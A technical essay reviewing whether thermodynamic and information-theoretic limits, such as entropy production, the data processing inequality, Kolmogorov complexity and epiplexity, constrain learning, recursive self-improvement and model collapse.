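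If a network fits every training example perfectly, every batch gives a slope of zero and the noise disappears. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) saw this effect when they trained two versions of an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 at many fixed learning rates. They estimated the loss and the entropy of the weights, and defined temperature as the change in loss divided by the change in entropy. In the smaller network, which couldn't memorise all the pictures, the temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. In the larger one, it fell towards zero during training whenever the learning rate was low, whereas a physical heat bath doesn't go cold when an object in it reaches its lowest point.

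Step size causes another problem. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes SGD as downhill motion in a landscape that changes with every batch. Its simplest example has one weight and a bowl-shaped loss whose curvature varies from batch to batch. If the curvature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 3.5, and the learning rate is 0.5, the usual Langevin equation predicts that the weight's distribution will settle at a finite width. Under the actual update rule, the distribution's variance grows by more than 12% at every step. The theory also predicts that the distribution keeps spreading along nearly flat directions, and the paper reports observing this in vision and language models.

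The standard physical definition of entropy production fails for SGD too. It compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. With a finite dataset, an SGD step can reach only a finite number of points, and often no possible step leads exactly back. The reverse probability is then zero and the entropy production infinite. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gets a finite answer by adding hypothetical noise, multiplying the entropy production by the strength of that noise, and then letting the noise shrink to zero. The result is proportional to the squared length of the update. It is a useful measure of irreversibility, but it is a different quantity from the entropy that a chip releases into its cooling water, despite the shared name and some resemblance.

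### Does explosive growth need vanishing entropy production?

Near the end of the January paper, Okanohara argues that anyone who claims "instantaneous or arbitrarily explosive intelligence growth" is tacitly assuming that entropy production can shrink to zero, that the learner has unlimited time, or that the theory doesn't apply. Okanohara presents this as "a conceptual implication rather than a concrete bound on any specific learning system", and adds that it doesn't rule out rapid improvement.

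Even as a conceptual point, it is weaker than it sounds. In one unit of time, the speed limit implies

improvement in average loss ≥ W² + T × (fall in the cloud's entropy).

The inequality sets a minimum on how much a model improves, but no maximum. In the Gaussian example, the minimum is about 9.9 and the actual improvement was 25, but an improvement of a million would also satisfy the inequality. It implies that weights moving far in a short time must have come down a steep slope.

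If the loss and the noise in that example are both 100 times as large, the cloud follows the same path in a hundredth of the time, and its entropy production rises from 24.9 to about 2,490. In this model, then, fast learning comes with large entropy production. Explosive learning would come with an enormous amount, though the amount would be infinite only if the cloud jumped instantaneously. This is not an obstacle to fast learning, because Σ is a sum of squared speeds in weight space and does not draw on a limited supply, as electricity use draws on the output of a power station.

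Entropy production also measures movement, which may not be progress. In one example from the sequel, which Okanohara revised substantially in September 2026, a whole cloud moves one unit away and then returns to where it began. Over one unit of time, this produces about 4.9 units of entropy. In another example, two targets are equally far from the starting point, but the only update available to the learner leads towards one of them, so it cannot reach the other however large its budget. The revision withdraws several earlier claims, including that dissipation generally implies forgetting. A self-improving system could also change its architecture, and then its old and new weights would not lie in the same space.

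*Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (Kobayashi and Dechant, 2026) derives an upper limit on how fast a system can learn, measured by how much Fisher information its weights can gain per step. The paper assumes that a hidden parameter, such as the slope of a line, generates the data. Fisher information is larger when someone could estimate that parameter more precisely from the trained weights.

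They tested the limit only in linear regression. In the simplest case, the data are points scattered around a line with a noise variance of 0.25, the inputs have a variance of 1, and each batch contains 100 points. The highest rate of gain is then 100 × 1/0.25 = 400 units per step, which equals the Fisher information that 100 fresh points contain about the slope. Larger batches or less noisy data raise the limit. Physical temperature doesn't appear in the calculation, so the limit depends on the information in the data and not on heat.

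### What the description can predict

The thermodynamic description has proved useful for choosing learning rates. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss landscape of a language model as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. Training drifts slowly along the river while bouncing quickly between the valley walls.

Take one direction across the valley, with loss ½ax², where a is the steepness. Each step pulls x back towards zero by ηax and adds a random error of typical size ησ. When the two effects balance, the variance of x is about ησ²/(2a), so the bouncing adds about

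½a × ησ²/(2a) = ησ²/4

to the average loss. The steepness cancels. Physicists know the same result as the equipartition theorem, according to which a stiff spring and a soft one hold the same average thermal energy. The prediction is that the extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, whatever the shape of the valley.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the small version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a learning rate of 0.0006 and then lowered the rate over the last 1,000 steps to a different final value in each run. Except at low final rates, the loss followed a straight line, 3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate). Halving the final rate from 0.0006 to 0.0003 therefore lowered the loss from about 3.21 to 3.18. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose again below that. They attribute this rise to the rate falling too quickly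 for the bouncing to die down, much as a hot object needs time to cool. According to the theory, the best way to lower the rate in a simple valley is to halve it at once and then reduce it roughly in inverse proportion to time.

The comparison with temperature works as long as the weights stay in the same valley. Ziyin and colleagues predicted that in a network with many possible valleys, a higher learning rate can push the weights into regions where the updates are smaller. They trained a small network, similar to a language model, to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, and after 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, whereas in a simple linear model they fluctuated more. They therefore warn that calling the learning rate a temperature can be quite misleading.

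## Does the data processing inequality forbid self-improvement?

The data processing inequality applies to neural networks without any analogy to heat, because it holds for every chain of random variables and some ways of training models form such a chain. Suppose a language model writes a large amount of text, and its developers train a successor only on that text. Any information in the text about the world must already have been in the first model, so it seems the successor can't contain more information about the world than the first model did.

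### The argument in steps

Let W be the facts about the world that matter for the task. W must be uncertain for the argument to work, because nothing can carry information about a quantity with only one possible value. So W ranges over the ways the world might have been.

1. The first model's weights depend on W only through its training data.
2. The model's outputs depend on W only through its weights. The random numbers it uses to choose tokens have nothing to do with W.
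3. The successor's weights depend on W only through those outputs.
4. The successor therefore has no more information about W than the first model.
5. A model can become more capable only by gaining information about the world.
6. The successor therefore can't be more capable than the first model.

Under the first three premises, the world, the data, the first model, its outputs and the successor form a chain. Step 4 then follows from the data processing inequality:

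I(W; successor) ≤ I(W; first model) ≤ I(W; data).

Say W is the result of 1,000 fair coin tosses, and the training data list 600 of them. The first model can have at most 600 bits of information about W, and so can every later model, however much text each one writes. It wouldn't help to start the successor from a copy of the first model's weights, let several copies debate, or keep only the outputs the model is most confident about, because the results would still depend on W only through the first model.

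If premise 5 is also true, step 6 follows, so the argument is valid. In an early version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues went from information to ability in one sentence, claiming that a closed loop creates no knowledge and so cannot increase intelligence. The argument fails in practice because premise 3 is often false, and premise 5 is false in general.

### A signal from outside

Premise 3 fails if the successor also receives a signal V from somewhere else, such as an experimental result or a correction from a user. By the data processing inequality, the successor can't have more information than the first model and V have together. The chain rule splits that total into two parts:

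I(W; successor) ≤ I(W; first model) + I(W; V | first model).

The last term measures how much V would add for someone who already had the first model's weights. It is zero, for example, if V is a textbook that the model has fully absorbed.

Suppose the model has narrowed the location of a factory down to four equally likely towns, or 2 bits of uncertainty. It names one of them, and a person who has visited the factory answers yes or no. A yes identifies the town, and a no leaves three. The average uncertainty falls to 1.19 bits, so the answer provides 0.81 bits on average. Each informative signal raises the limit set by the inequality, so that limit is not fixed for a model that keeps receiving such signals.

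Outside signals are easy to overlook. When people publish only a model's best answers, developers may later train on that published text. Even if the model wrote every word, the selection carries information from the people who chose the answers.

### What a vote can add

Performance can also improve in a completely closed loop. Suppose a model answers a yes-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its answers on repeated attempts are independent. If it answers three times, the majority is right when all three answers are right or exactly two are:

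0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The vote of three is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and a vote of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. If yes and no are equally likely to be correct, a single answer carries 0.029 bits of information about the correct answer, and the vote of three carries 0.064 bits.

This is consistent with the inequality, because the weights contain more information than any one answer. If the model always favours the right answer, someone who could read its probabilities could answer every question correctly by picking the more likely answer. Sampling one answer loses most of that information, and voting recovers some of it.

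Training can make the gain permanent. A successor that learns to reproduce the results of the three-way votes gets 64.8% with a single answer. If each successor's votes then train the next, accuracy rises to 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%, with no outside signal at any point.

The first model's preferences limit how much voting can raise accuracy. Suppose it favours the right answer on 70% of questions, giving it 60% of the time, and favours the wrong answer on the other 30%, where it is right only 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy starts at 54%. Repeated voting makes it more certain of whichever answer it already favoured. Accuracy therefore approaches 70% but can't exceed it, because nothing in the loop identifies the 30% of answers that are wrong. Voting also doesn't improve a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, even if it is right on 60% of questions.

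*The Mirror Loop* (2025) applies the closed-loop argument to a model that rereads and revises its own text without any training. It argues that if the text is already the model's best attempt, revision can rephrase it but the model "cannot learn". Repeated revision applies the same function until the text stops changing. But a model's first attempt often isn't its best, as the voting example shows, and repeating one function can work very well. For example, repeatedly replacing a guess x with x/2 + 1/x approximates the square root of 2. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.41667, then 1.414216, which is off by about two millionths. *The Mirror Loop* grants that the text a model settles on may be correct, but argues that this isn't guaranteed.

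### Questions with fixed answers

The square root of 2 and 17 × 24 each have only one possible value, so their Shannon entropy is zero and no signal can carry information about them. The same is true of the best move in a given chess position, which someone who knows the rules could in principle find by following every line of play to the end. The inequality compares how much information two systems have about W. If W is the best move, that amount is zero bits for both a beginner and a grandmaster, so the inequality can't be used to determine whether a beginner can become a grandmaster.

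AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules of the game. It later beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. The rules acted as a verifier, because they determined the winner regardless of what AlphaZero predicted. But they added no Shannon information during training, since AlphaZero had them from the start.

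Mathematics works the same way when the axioms are known. Someone who proves a theorem learns something in the everyday sense but gains no Shannon information, because Shannon's measure doesn't count the work of getting from axioms to theorem. Usable information, a measure that depends on the learner's computing power, does count it. The argument against self-improvement is much stronger for facts that no amount of thinking can supply, such as what a stranger ate for breakfast.

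### Benthall's argument about prediction

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, took computation into account and still concluded that self-improvement would run into limits. The paper responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled the growth of a system's intelligence I as

dI/dt = O/R.

O is the effort put into improving the system, and R is its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. If O grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, I, while R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that if R also grows in proportion to I, intelligence grows only linearly.

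Benthall then asked how recalcitrant prediction is. An ideal predictor starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Benthall lists four ways to improve it:

- **Accuracy.** The system can calculate the update more exactly, until the calculation is perfect.
- **Speed.** The system can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
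- **Prior.** A better prior would help, but the system has no intelligent way to choose one without data.
- **Data.** Better data would help without any fixed limit, but the system has to interact with the world to get them.

Benthall concluded that changing the algorithm alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, and that a system would need faster hardware and better data above all. Similarly, the data processing inequality limits how much information processing can yield, and new observations can raise that limit.

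In the LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper*, one commenter replied that Benthall had shown only that a limit exists, not that it is anywhere near human intelligence. Another pointed out that real reasoners have little memory and data, so much of their skill lies in finding good approximations. A system could therefore improve a great deal before its calculations were perfect. It could also learn a good prior from earlier experience.

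The second commenter added that recalcitrance would have to rise at least linearly with intelligence over the range that matters, and that Benthall had given little evidence that it does. How fast recalcitrance rises makes a large difference. Suppose O equals I, and intelligence starts at 1. After 20 units of time, it reaches 21 if R equals I, 121 if R equals the square root of I, and about 485 million if R stays at 1. Benthall's analysis of prediction doesn't determine which of these is closest to the truth.

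Benthall accepts that the argument is not decisive, and told the commenters that its purpose was to shift attention from AI theory to how society collects and keeps data. The commenter who asked about linear growth agreed that restricting data would probably slow an intelligence explosion, but added that a system with internet access would already have far more data than it could process in a reasonable time.

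### Program length as a limit

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, gives critics a way around the problem of fixed answers, since nothing needs to be uncertain. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

We can prove this by joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f and adding c bits of instructions for feeding the output of the first into the second. The combined program prints f(x), so the shortest program that prints f(x) can't be longer than the combined one.

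A program that writes its own successor can therefore increase its complexity by at most a constant. These constants don't add up over many generations, because "start with this program and repeat n times" describes the nth generation. Only n grows in this description, and a standard code needs at most 30 bits for any number up to a million, so a million generations increase complexity by at most 30 bits plus a constant.

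Levin's results cover the information that one string, x, has about another, y, measured by how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones. Applying a program to x can increase this information by at most roughly the program's length. Random choices add little, because the chance of gaining m bits by luck falls approximately as 2⁻ᵐ. A gain of 20 bits, for example, has about a one-in-a-million chance.

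These limits matter because no short program can learn to predict everything. Legg (2006) proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* for predictors that read the beginning of an endless sequence and guess the next bit, with unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Any predictor that can learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant.

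The proof constructs a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the earlier terms, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor were much simpler than n, the sequence would be one of those the predictor is supposed to learn, which is a contradiction.

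Together, these results mean that a program can't rewrite itself into a predictor that learns all sequences of much greater complexity. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong discussion, is about whether this rules out self-improvement.

### Does complexity limit capability?

Other results in Legg's paper suggest that this limit hardly matters in practice. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, although the sequence is vastly more complex than the predictor. More importantly, one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program produces in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. It does this by trying all programs up to a certain length. Legg notes that the sequences only a complex predictor can learn are practically impossible to compute.

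This short predictor is too slow to be useful in practice. After seeing 100 bits, it would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to guess the next one. The complexity limit doesn't prevent a successor from being far better just by being faster. A commenter in *Contra Anton* similarly argued that a machine can only build machines that it could also simulate, but that the real machine may run much faster than the simulation.

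AlphaZero shows how little complexity can have to do with skill. The same code can produce a beginner or a champion, with only the number of training games changed. If the random choices come from a generator with a fixed seed, the two sets of weights differ in complexity by only a few bits. Complexity can also rise without any benefit, as when someone appends the results of a million coin tosses to a program. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on such arguments, warns that the word "complexity" misleadingly suggests a huge machine full of gears.

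Legg also found a limit on what a system can prove about its successors. Above some level of complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, no fixed set of axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a predictor and then print it, but any such predictor is too complex for a short program to print. A system that required such a proof before replacing itself would eventually be unable to do so. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs that a successor gives the same answers faster.

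### Mahoney's self-improving programs

Matt Mahoney, a data compression researcher, tried to define self-improvement that involves no outside help. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list message about recursive self-improvement, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation in which agents work out for themselves how to become more intelligent. Mahoney excluded programs that change at random while an external test selects the best, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve.

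Mahoney drafted such a model later that year, and Yampolskiy summarises it in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. In the model, a goal is a function that scores each possible output, and a program improves on another if it does better under a time limit. Mahoney had also written a working example and called it rather trivial.

Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, a thread on the same list, objected that there is no real difference between a program and its data, so a program that "rewrites itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed. Under the draft's definitions, self-improvement was the same as running an ordinary program whose output gets better with more time. A chess program that looks further ahead when given more time would count as self-improving.

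Mahoney still wanted a definition that excluded outside information. The agents would have to start with a goal, a way to calculate it, and a way to test whether they were getting closer. By this standard, he counted computer-aided design of faster computers as self-improvement, but not machine learning, evolution or human education. An AI system that ran experiments and learned from the results would not count either, so a limit on Mahoney's programs would not apply to it. Even for his programs, the complexity limit allows large gains. They have a built-in test, which Ashby's intelligence amplifier needs to pick out good answers, and they may need only time to find those answers.

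### A claimed escape from the inequality

In the early version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues claimed that one kind of learning could escape the data processing inequality. They argued that ordinary networks learn only statistical patterns, while another method could search for short programs that explain the data. This method weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, it might find the program "print the even numbers" and predict 10 and 12, which aren't in the data. They treated the preference for short programs as outside information and claimed that it could keep a model close to the truth even as fresh data dwindled to nothing, as long as the truth was simple.

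The method may well predict better, but it doesn't escape the inequality. The proof covers every way of processing data, including a search through programs. The weights are also the same whatever the world is like, so they carry no information about W. (If designers had chosen them after studying the world, they would be an outside signal like V.)

Suppose two rules fit the data equally well, and the simpler one is true in 90% of possible worlds. A learner that always picks the simpler rule is right 90% of the time. But it makes the same choice in every world, so its choice carries no information about which rule is true. A good prior can therefore improve performance without adding mutual information, which contradicts premise 5 but not the inequality.

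In the later version, Zenil and colleagues withdrew the claim of an escape. They describe practical methods of this kind as finite tools for finding mechanisms, and say that they do not violate conservation of algorithmic information, the principle behind Levin's results.

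## Can computation alone produce new usable information?

AlphaZero became a chess champion using only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in its weights came from. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the network has tens of millions of weights, and the researchers estimate that it holds megabytes of chess knowledge. Neither Shannon information nor Kolmogorov complexity can account for this increase.

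Another short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player that can't search that far needs something else, such as a way to judge which positions are promising, and that takes much more space to describe than the search program.

Philosophers know an older form of the puzzle. On one common view, a statement's information is the set of possibilities it rules out. A valid argument's conclusion rules out nothing that its premises didn't, so a proof should never tell anyone anything new. In the 1970s Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". He answered it by distinguishing depth information, which deduction can't increase, from surface information, which it can.

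### Present but out of reach

Zenil and colleagues show with a simple search how information can be present without being available. Someone has marked one of n positions at random. A complete record of the positions identifies the marked one, so it contains log₂ n bits about where the mark is. A searcher has time to inspect only b positions. With probability b/n the searcher finds the mark, and otherwise it is equally likely to be in any of the n − b positions left. The searcher's average gain is therefore

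log₂ n − [(n − b)/n] log₂(n − b).

With 16 positions, the record contains 4 bits throughout. The searcher has 1.3 bits on average after 4 looks, 2.5 bits after 8, and all 4 bits after 15, because ruling out 15 positions leaves only one. More work gives the searcher more information, up to the 4 bits the record contains.

The data processing inequality sets the same upper limit for a searcher who looks once and one who looks 15 times. Zenil and colleagues conclude that we can't use the inequality to predict which of two methods will learn more from the same data.

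### Usable information

The value of 17 × 24 is not uncertain, as the mark's position is in the search, so measuring what a learner gains by working it out requires a different measure from Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode an outcome using the best possible predictor. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a version that allows only predictors from a chosen family, such as those that run within a certain time. The usable information that X holds about Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers this restricted entropy of Y.

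Suppose X is a pair of fair coin tosses and Y is whether they match. The mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit. A predictor that can read only one value gets no usable information from X, because Y is fifty-fifty whichever toss it reads. If someone compares the two tosses and writes down "match" or "no match", the same predictor can read that instead and get the whole bit. Processing X has raised the usable information from 0 bits to 1 while the mutual information has stayed at 1, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information.

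Multiplication works the same way if the questions are random. The question determines the answer, so the answer's Shannon entropy given the question is zero. But the restricted entropy is high for a family of predictors too weak to multiply.

Finzi and colleagues see two problems with this measure. It limits the time for using a predictor but not the time for finding it, so the family may include networks that no feasible training run would produce. The restricted entropy also measures only how unpredictable the data remain, so it can't be used to tell whether a learner predicts badly because the data are random or because it has more to learn.

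### Epiplexity

Their own measure splits the information in data into structure and randomness, as they appear to an observer with limited computing power. Imagine sending someone a data set in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and the second is whatever extra bits the receiver needs to reconstruct the actual data with its help. Consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

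|P| + average of log₂ [1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data. The other term is the time-bounded entropy.

Suppose a coin that lands heads nine times in ten is tossed a million times. A program that treats the coin as fair needs a million extra bits to specify the results. A program that includes the bias is slightly longer but needs only 469,000 extra bits, so the total is smaller. The data therefore have a time-bounded entropy of 469,000 bits and very little epiplexity, because the bias is the only thing to learn. A million alternating heads and tails have almost no time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. Data have high epiplexity only when the program that gives the smallest total is long because it contains many different regularities.

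In Takahashi and Hayashi's limit on learning per joule, "epiplexity" instead means a mutual information, so the data processing inequality does apply to it.

### Randomness from a short seed

The clearest proof that computation can create information, for a limited observer, concerns pseudorandom generators. These programs stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from true randomness. If a generator turns k random bits into n bits, the output's Shannon entropy is still only k. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is at least

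n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the tiny advantage that the best fast test has over guessing. For a good generator that stretches 256 bits to a million, an observer without time to try all the seeds faces practically a million bits of randomness.

The proof uses any successful compressor as a test for randomness. Let P be a fast program that assigns probabilities to strings of n bits. P compresses a string by at least t bits if it gives the string a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can meet this condition. A truly random string has at most a 2^−t chance of meeting it, and running P checks this quickly. If the generator's outputs met the condition noticeably more often, P would provide a fast test for telling them from random strings, and no such test exists for a good generator. So the chance of saving at least one bit is at most about 1/2, the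 chance of saving at least two is at most about 1/4, and so on. Adding these up limits the average saving to a bit or two, plus nε.

A learner cannot use this information. The same theorem shows that the output's epiplexity is at most a small constant plus nε, because the observer can do no better than treat the string as random. The theorem assumes that good generators exist, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved.

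The theoretical result for structure is much weaker. Under similar assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20, so the case that computation can create large amounts of learnable structure depends on experiments.

### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks. To measure how much a network has learned, Finzi and colleagues look at its training run rather than the number of weights, because a huge network trained on a few examples has many weights but has learned hardly anything.

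Suppose the sender encodes each piece of training data with the model as it stands, and then both sender and receiver train their copies on that piece. By the end, the receiver has the data and an identical trained model. The total cost is the sum of the losses along the way. Subtracting what the same data would cost with the final model leaves an estimate for the model alone:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss when the model first met each piece − loss of the final model on it).

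On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 6 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. If the loss makes the same steady drop in the first 1,000 tokens and then stays flat, the area is 1,000 bits. On random data the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero.

For a fixed data set, more computing power raises this estimate only up to a limit. Finzi and colleagues combine the estimate with published formulas for how a language model's loss falls as the model and its data set grow. With their constants, a trillion tokens of text yield at most about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, however large the model. Ten times as much text would raise that limit about fivefold. People have to write the additional text, but a computer can generate more examples from a simulation on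 demand.

### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues tested whether very simple programs can produce structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. This leaves 256 possible rules, each of which takes eight bits to specify. They compared three:

- **Rule 15.** Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
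- **Rule 30.** Each cell takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
- **Rule 54.** Each cell keeps its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1.

Language models were given a row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row 48 steps later. The estimates were for 100 million tokens of these predictions. The starting row fully determines the later row, so by Shannon's measure the later row adds no information in any of the three cases.

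The models learned rule 15 almost immediately. Applying it for 48 steps only shifts the row, so there was little to learn and little left unpredictable. They made no progress on rule 30 and could predict its output no better than random data. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as training continued, which gave a high epiplexity along with some remaining randomness. Generating the data took about the same amount of computation each time, but the eight-bit rule determined whether the result contained structure, noise or little of either.

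Part of the difference is how easily the computation can be undone. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a short, fast program can reverse a function, the function can add little to the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Rule 15, for example, can be undone by shifting the row back. But being hard to reverse doesn't guarantee structure, since researchers believe that rule 30 is also hard to reverse, and it produces little structure.

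The models probably learned a set of shortcuts for rule 54. Its rows contain patterns that travel and collide in regular ways, and a model without the computing power to simulate every step can still predict a good deal from these patterns. In another experiment with rule 54, over 64 steps, some models had to write out the row after every fourth step before giving the final one. With little computing power, they did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain level of computing power, they suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the short rule itself.

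A learner with more computing power can therefore find less structure in the same data, so epiplexity doesn't measure skill. It also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated market crises, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code.

### Learning more than the generator contains

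A learner may also need abilities that the process behind its data never used. A crime novelist can choose the murderer first, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues took this example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and built a mathematical version of it. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The models received the sequences but only part of the table.

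The program only looked up each probability in a table and drew a symbol. The models learned to do the same for the parts of the table they could see, and to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. Their final loss matched the theoretical best for using both methods. Epiplexity was higher when the models saw only part of the table, because they needed only one method when they saw all or none of it. This is good evidence against the idea that a model trained to imitate a process can learn only what the process does.

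### The same games in a different order

The chain rule gives the same total Shannon information whichever order the data come in, but order can matter a great deal to a learner with limited computing power. It's easy to multiply two large primes, but much harder to recover them from the product.

Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, formatted in two ways. One format listed the moves followed by the final position, which a model can work out by playing through the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict moves that would lead there. The second format was harder to predict overall but had higher epiplexity. With little computing power the difference disappeared, presumably because the models learned only surface patterns that both formats share.

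They then gave models of each kind 50,000 examples of a new task. The two kinds did equally well on chess puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first, the order with more structure, were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task. For example, a model could learn a great deal about the habits of Lichess players without getting better at judging positions.

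This experiment shows that just rearranging existing data can change how much a model learns from it. The chess games came from people, so the experiment doesn't show that computation can create knowledge from nothing.

### How good are the estimates?

The area under the loss curve isn't a rigorous estimate because it is the difference between two upper bounds, which isn't necessarily a bound on anything. For example, if the true lengths are 100 and 90 bits and the estimates are 110 and 105, the estimated difference is 5 bits instead of 10. The reasoning behind the subtraction also shows that a short program for the trained model exists, but not that the program runs within the time limit.

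*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for producing an actual code for a trained model. A student model generates candidate training examples using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A stronger teacher model picks which example the student trains on, and the code records only the index of that example. When the two models nearly agree, one of the first few examples is usually suitable, so the index is short. Each choice takes about D(Q||P) bits on average, where Q is the teacher's distribution and P is the student's. The receiver can rebuild the student from these choices without having the teacher.

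For models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the loss-curve estimate was well above the length of this code. The earlier paper had found that this estimate was typically several times too large, although the two methods ranked data sets similarly. With the new code, random and repetitive strings had little learnable structure, images had more and text had the most. The rankings therefore look more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, including the figure of 11 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of text. The new code is also flawed, because it never gets shorter when the student forgets something and it describes the student rather than the teacher.

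The group that made these checks includes three of the people who introduced epiplexity. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) independently studied almost the same loss-curve quantity. It proved that, on average, this quantity is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided that a certain condition holds. The condition compares how well the network fits its training labels with how far its weights determine those labels, and nobody can check it directly for a real network.

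In their experiments, networks with a higher value generalised worse. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 on the similar CIFAR-100, the value had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones.

The two readings are compatible, because Yang and colleagues compared different networks on similar data, while Finzi and colleagues compared different data. Most of Yang's networks also fitted their training pictures almost perfectly, so the quantity included labels they had memorised. Finzi and colleagues mostly showed each example to a model only once, which leaves less room for memorising. A high value alone doesn't show which reading applies. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. After about one pass, their guarantee for performance on new text got worse, because the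 code grew faster than the training loss fell.

For now, developers can use epiplexity to compare data sets, but they can't easily use it as a training target. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating it gives a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that a model could learn from directly.

### What more thinking can't supply

AlphaZero is a good example of a system that improved without gaining information about the outside world. It already had the rules of the game, and it used computation to learn to find good moves in seconds. The same can happen wherever a system's knowledge implies more than it has had time to work out, as in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm each result.

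Chess is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules fully define the game and AlphaZero had all of them. More computation can't supply missing facts, such as the results of coin tosses that a training set leaves out.

Simulations have the same limit. Training a model on a simulated climate can reveal storms and currents that the programmers never thought of, because the simulation's equations imply them. But only measurements of the real climate can show whether those equations are right.

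## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output?

In the simplest self-contained loop, each new model learns to imitate the previous one. The first model learns from real data and generates a training set, the second learns from that set and generates another, and so on. Later models often lose variety and accumulate errors, which researchers call model collapse. Some writers compare model collapse to the second law of thermodynamics, and Zenil and colleagues once used a theorem about model collapse to argue that autonomous self-improvement must fail.

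### A perfect copy changes nothing

Developers usually train a language model to minimise its log loss, the average of log₂ [1/R(x)], where R is the model's distribution. If the training examples x come from an earlier model with distribution Q, the average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q||R).

The successor can't change H(Q), and the relative entropy is zero only when R and Q are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, as Zenil and colleagues point out. It keeps all of its predecessor's abilities and mistakes, and so does every later copy, so the models neither improve nor collapse.

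The model that went from 60% to 97% by learning from its own votes is not an exception, because each successor was trained on a target that was already better than Q.

### A finite sample loses diversity

A successor can match Q exactly only if it is trained on unlimited output. The simplest possible learner draws N outputs from the old model and uses their frequencies as its own distribution. A model's diversity can be measured by the probability V that two randomly chosen outputs differ, which is 1 − Σ q(x)² for a model with distribution q.

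Now choose two outputs from the new model. Each is a copy of one of the N samples. With probability 1/N both are copies of the same sample, so they are identical. Otherwise they copy two separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability V. On average, then,

V_new = (1 − 1/N) × V_old.

With 100 samples per generation, each generation loses 1% of the remaining diversity on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. With a million samples per generation, 99.99% would be left.

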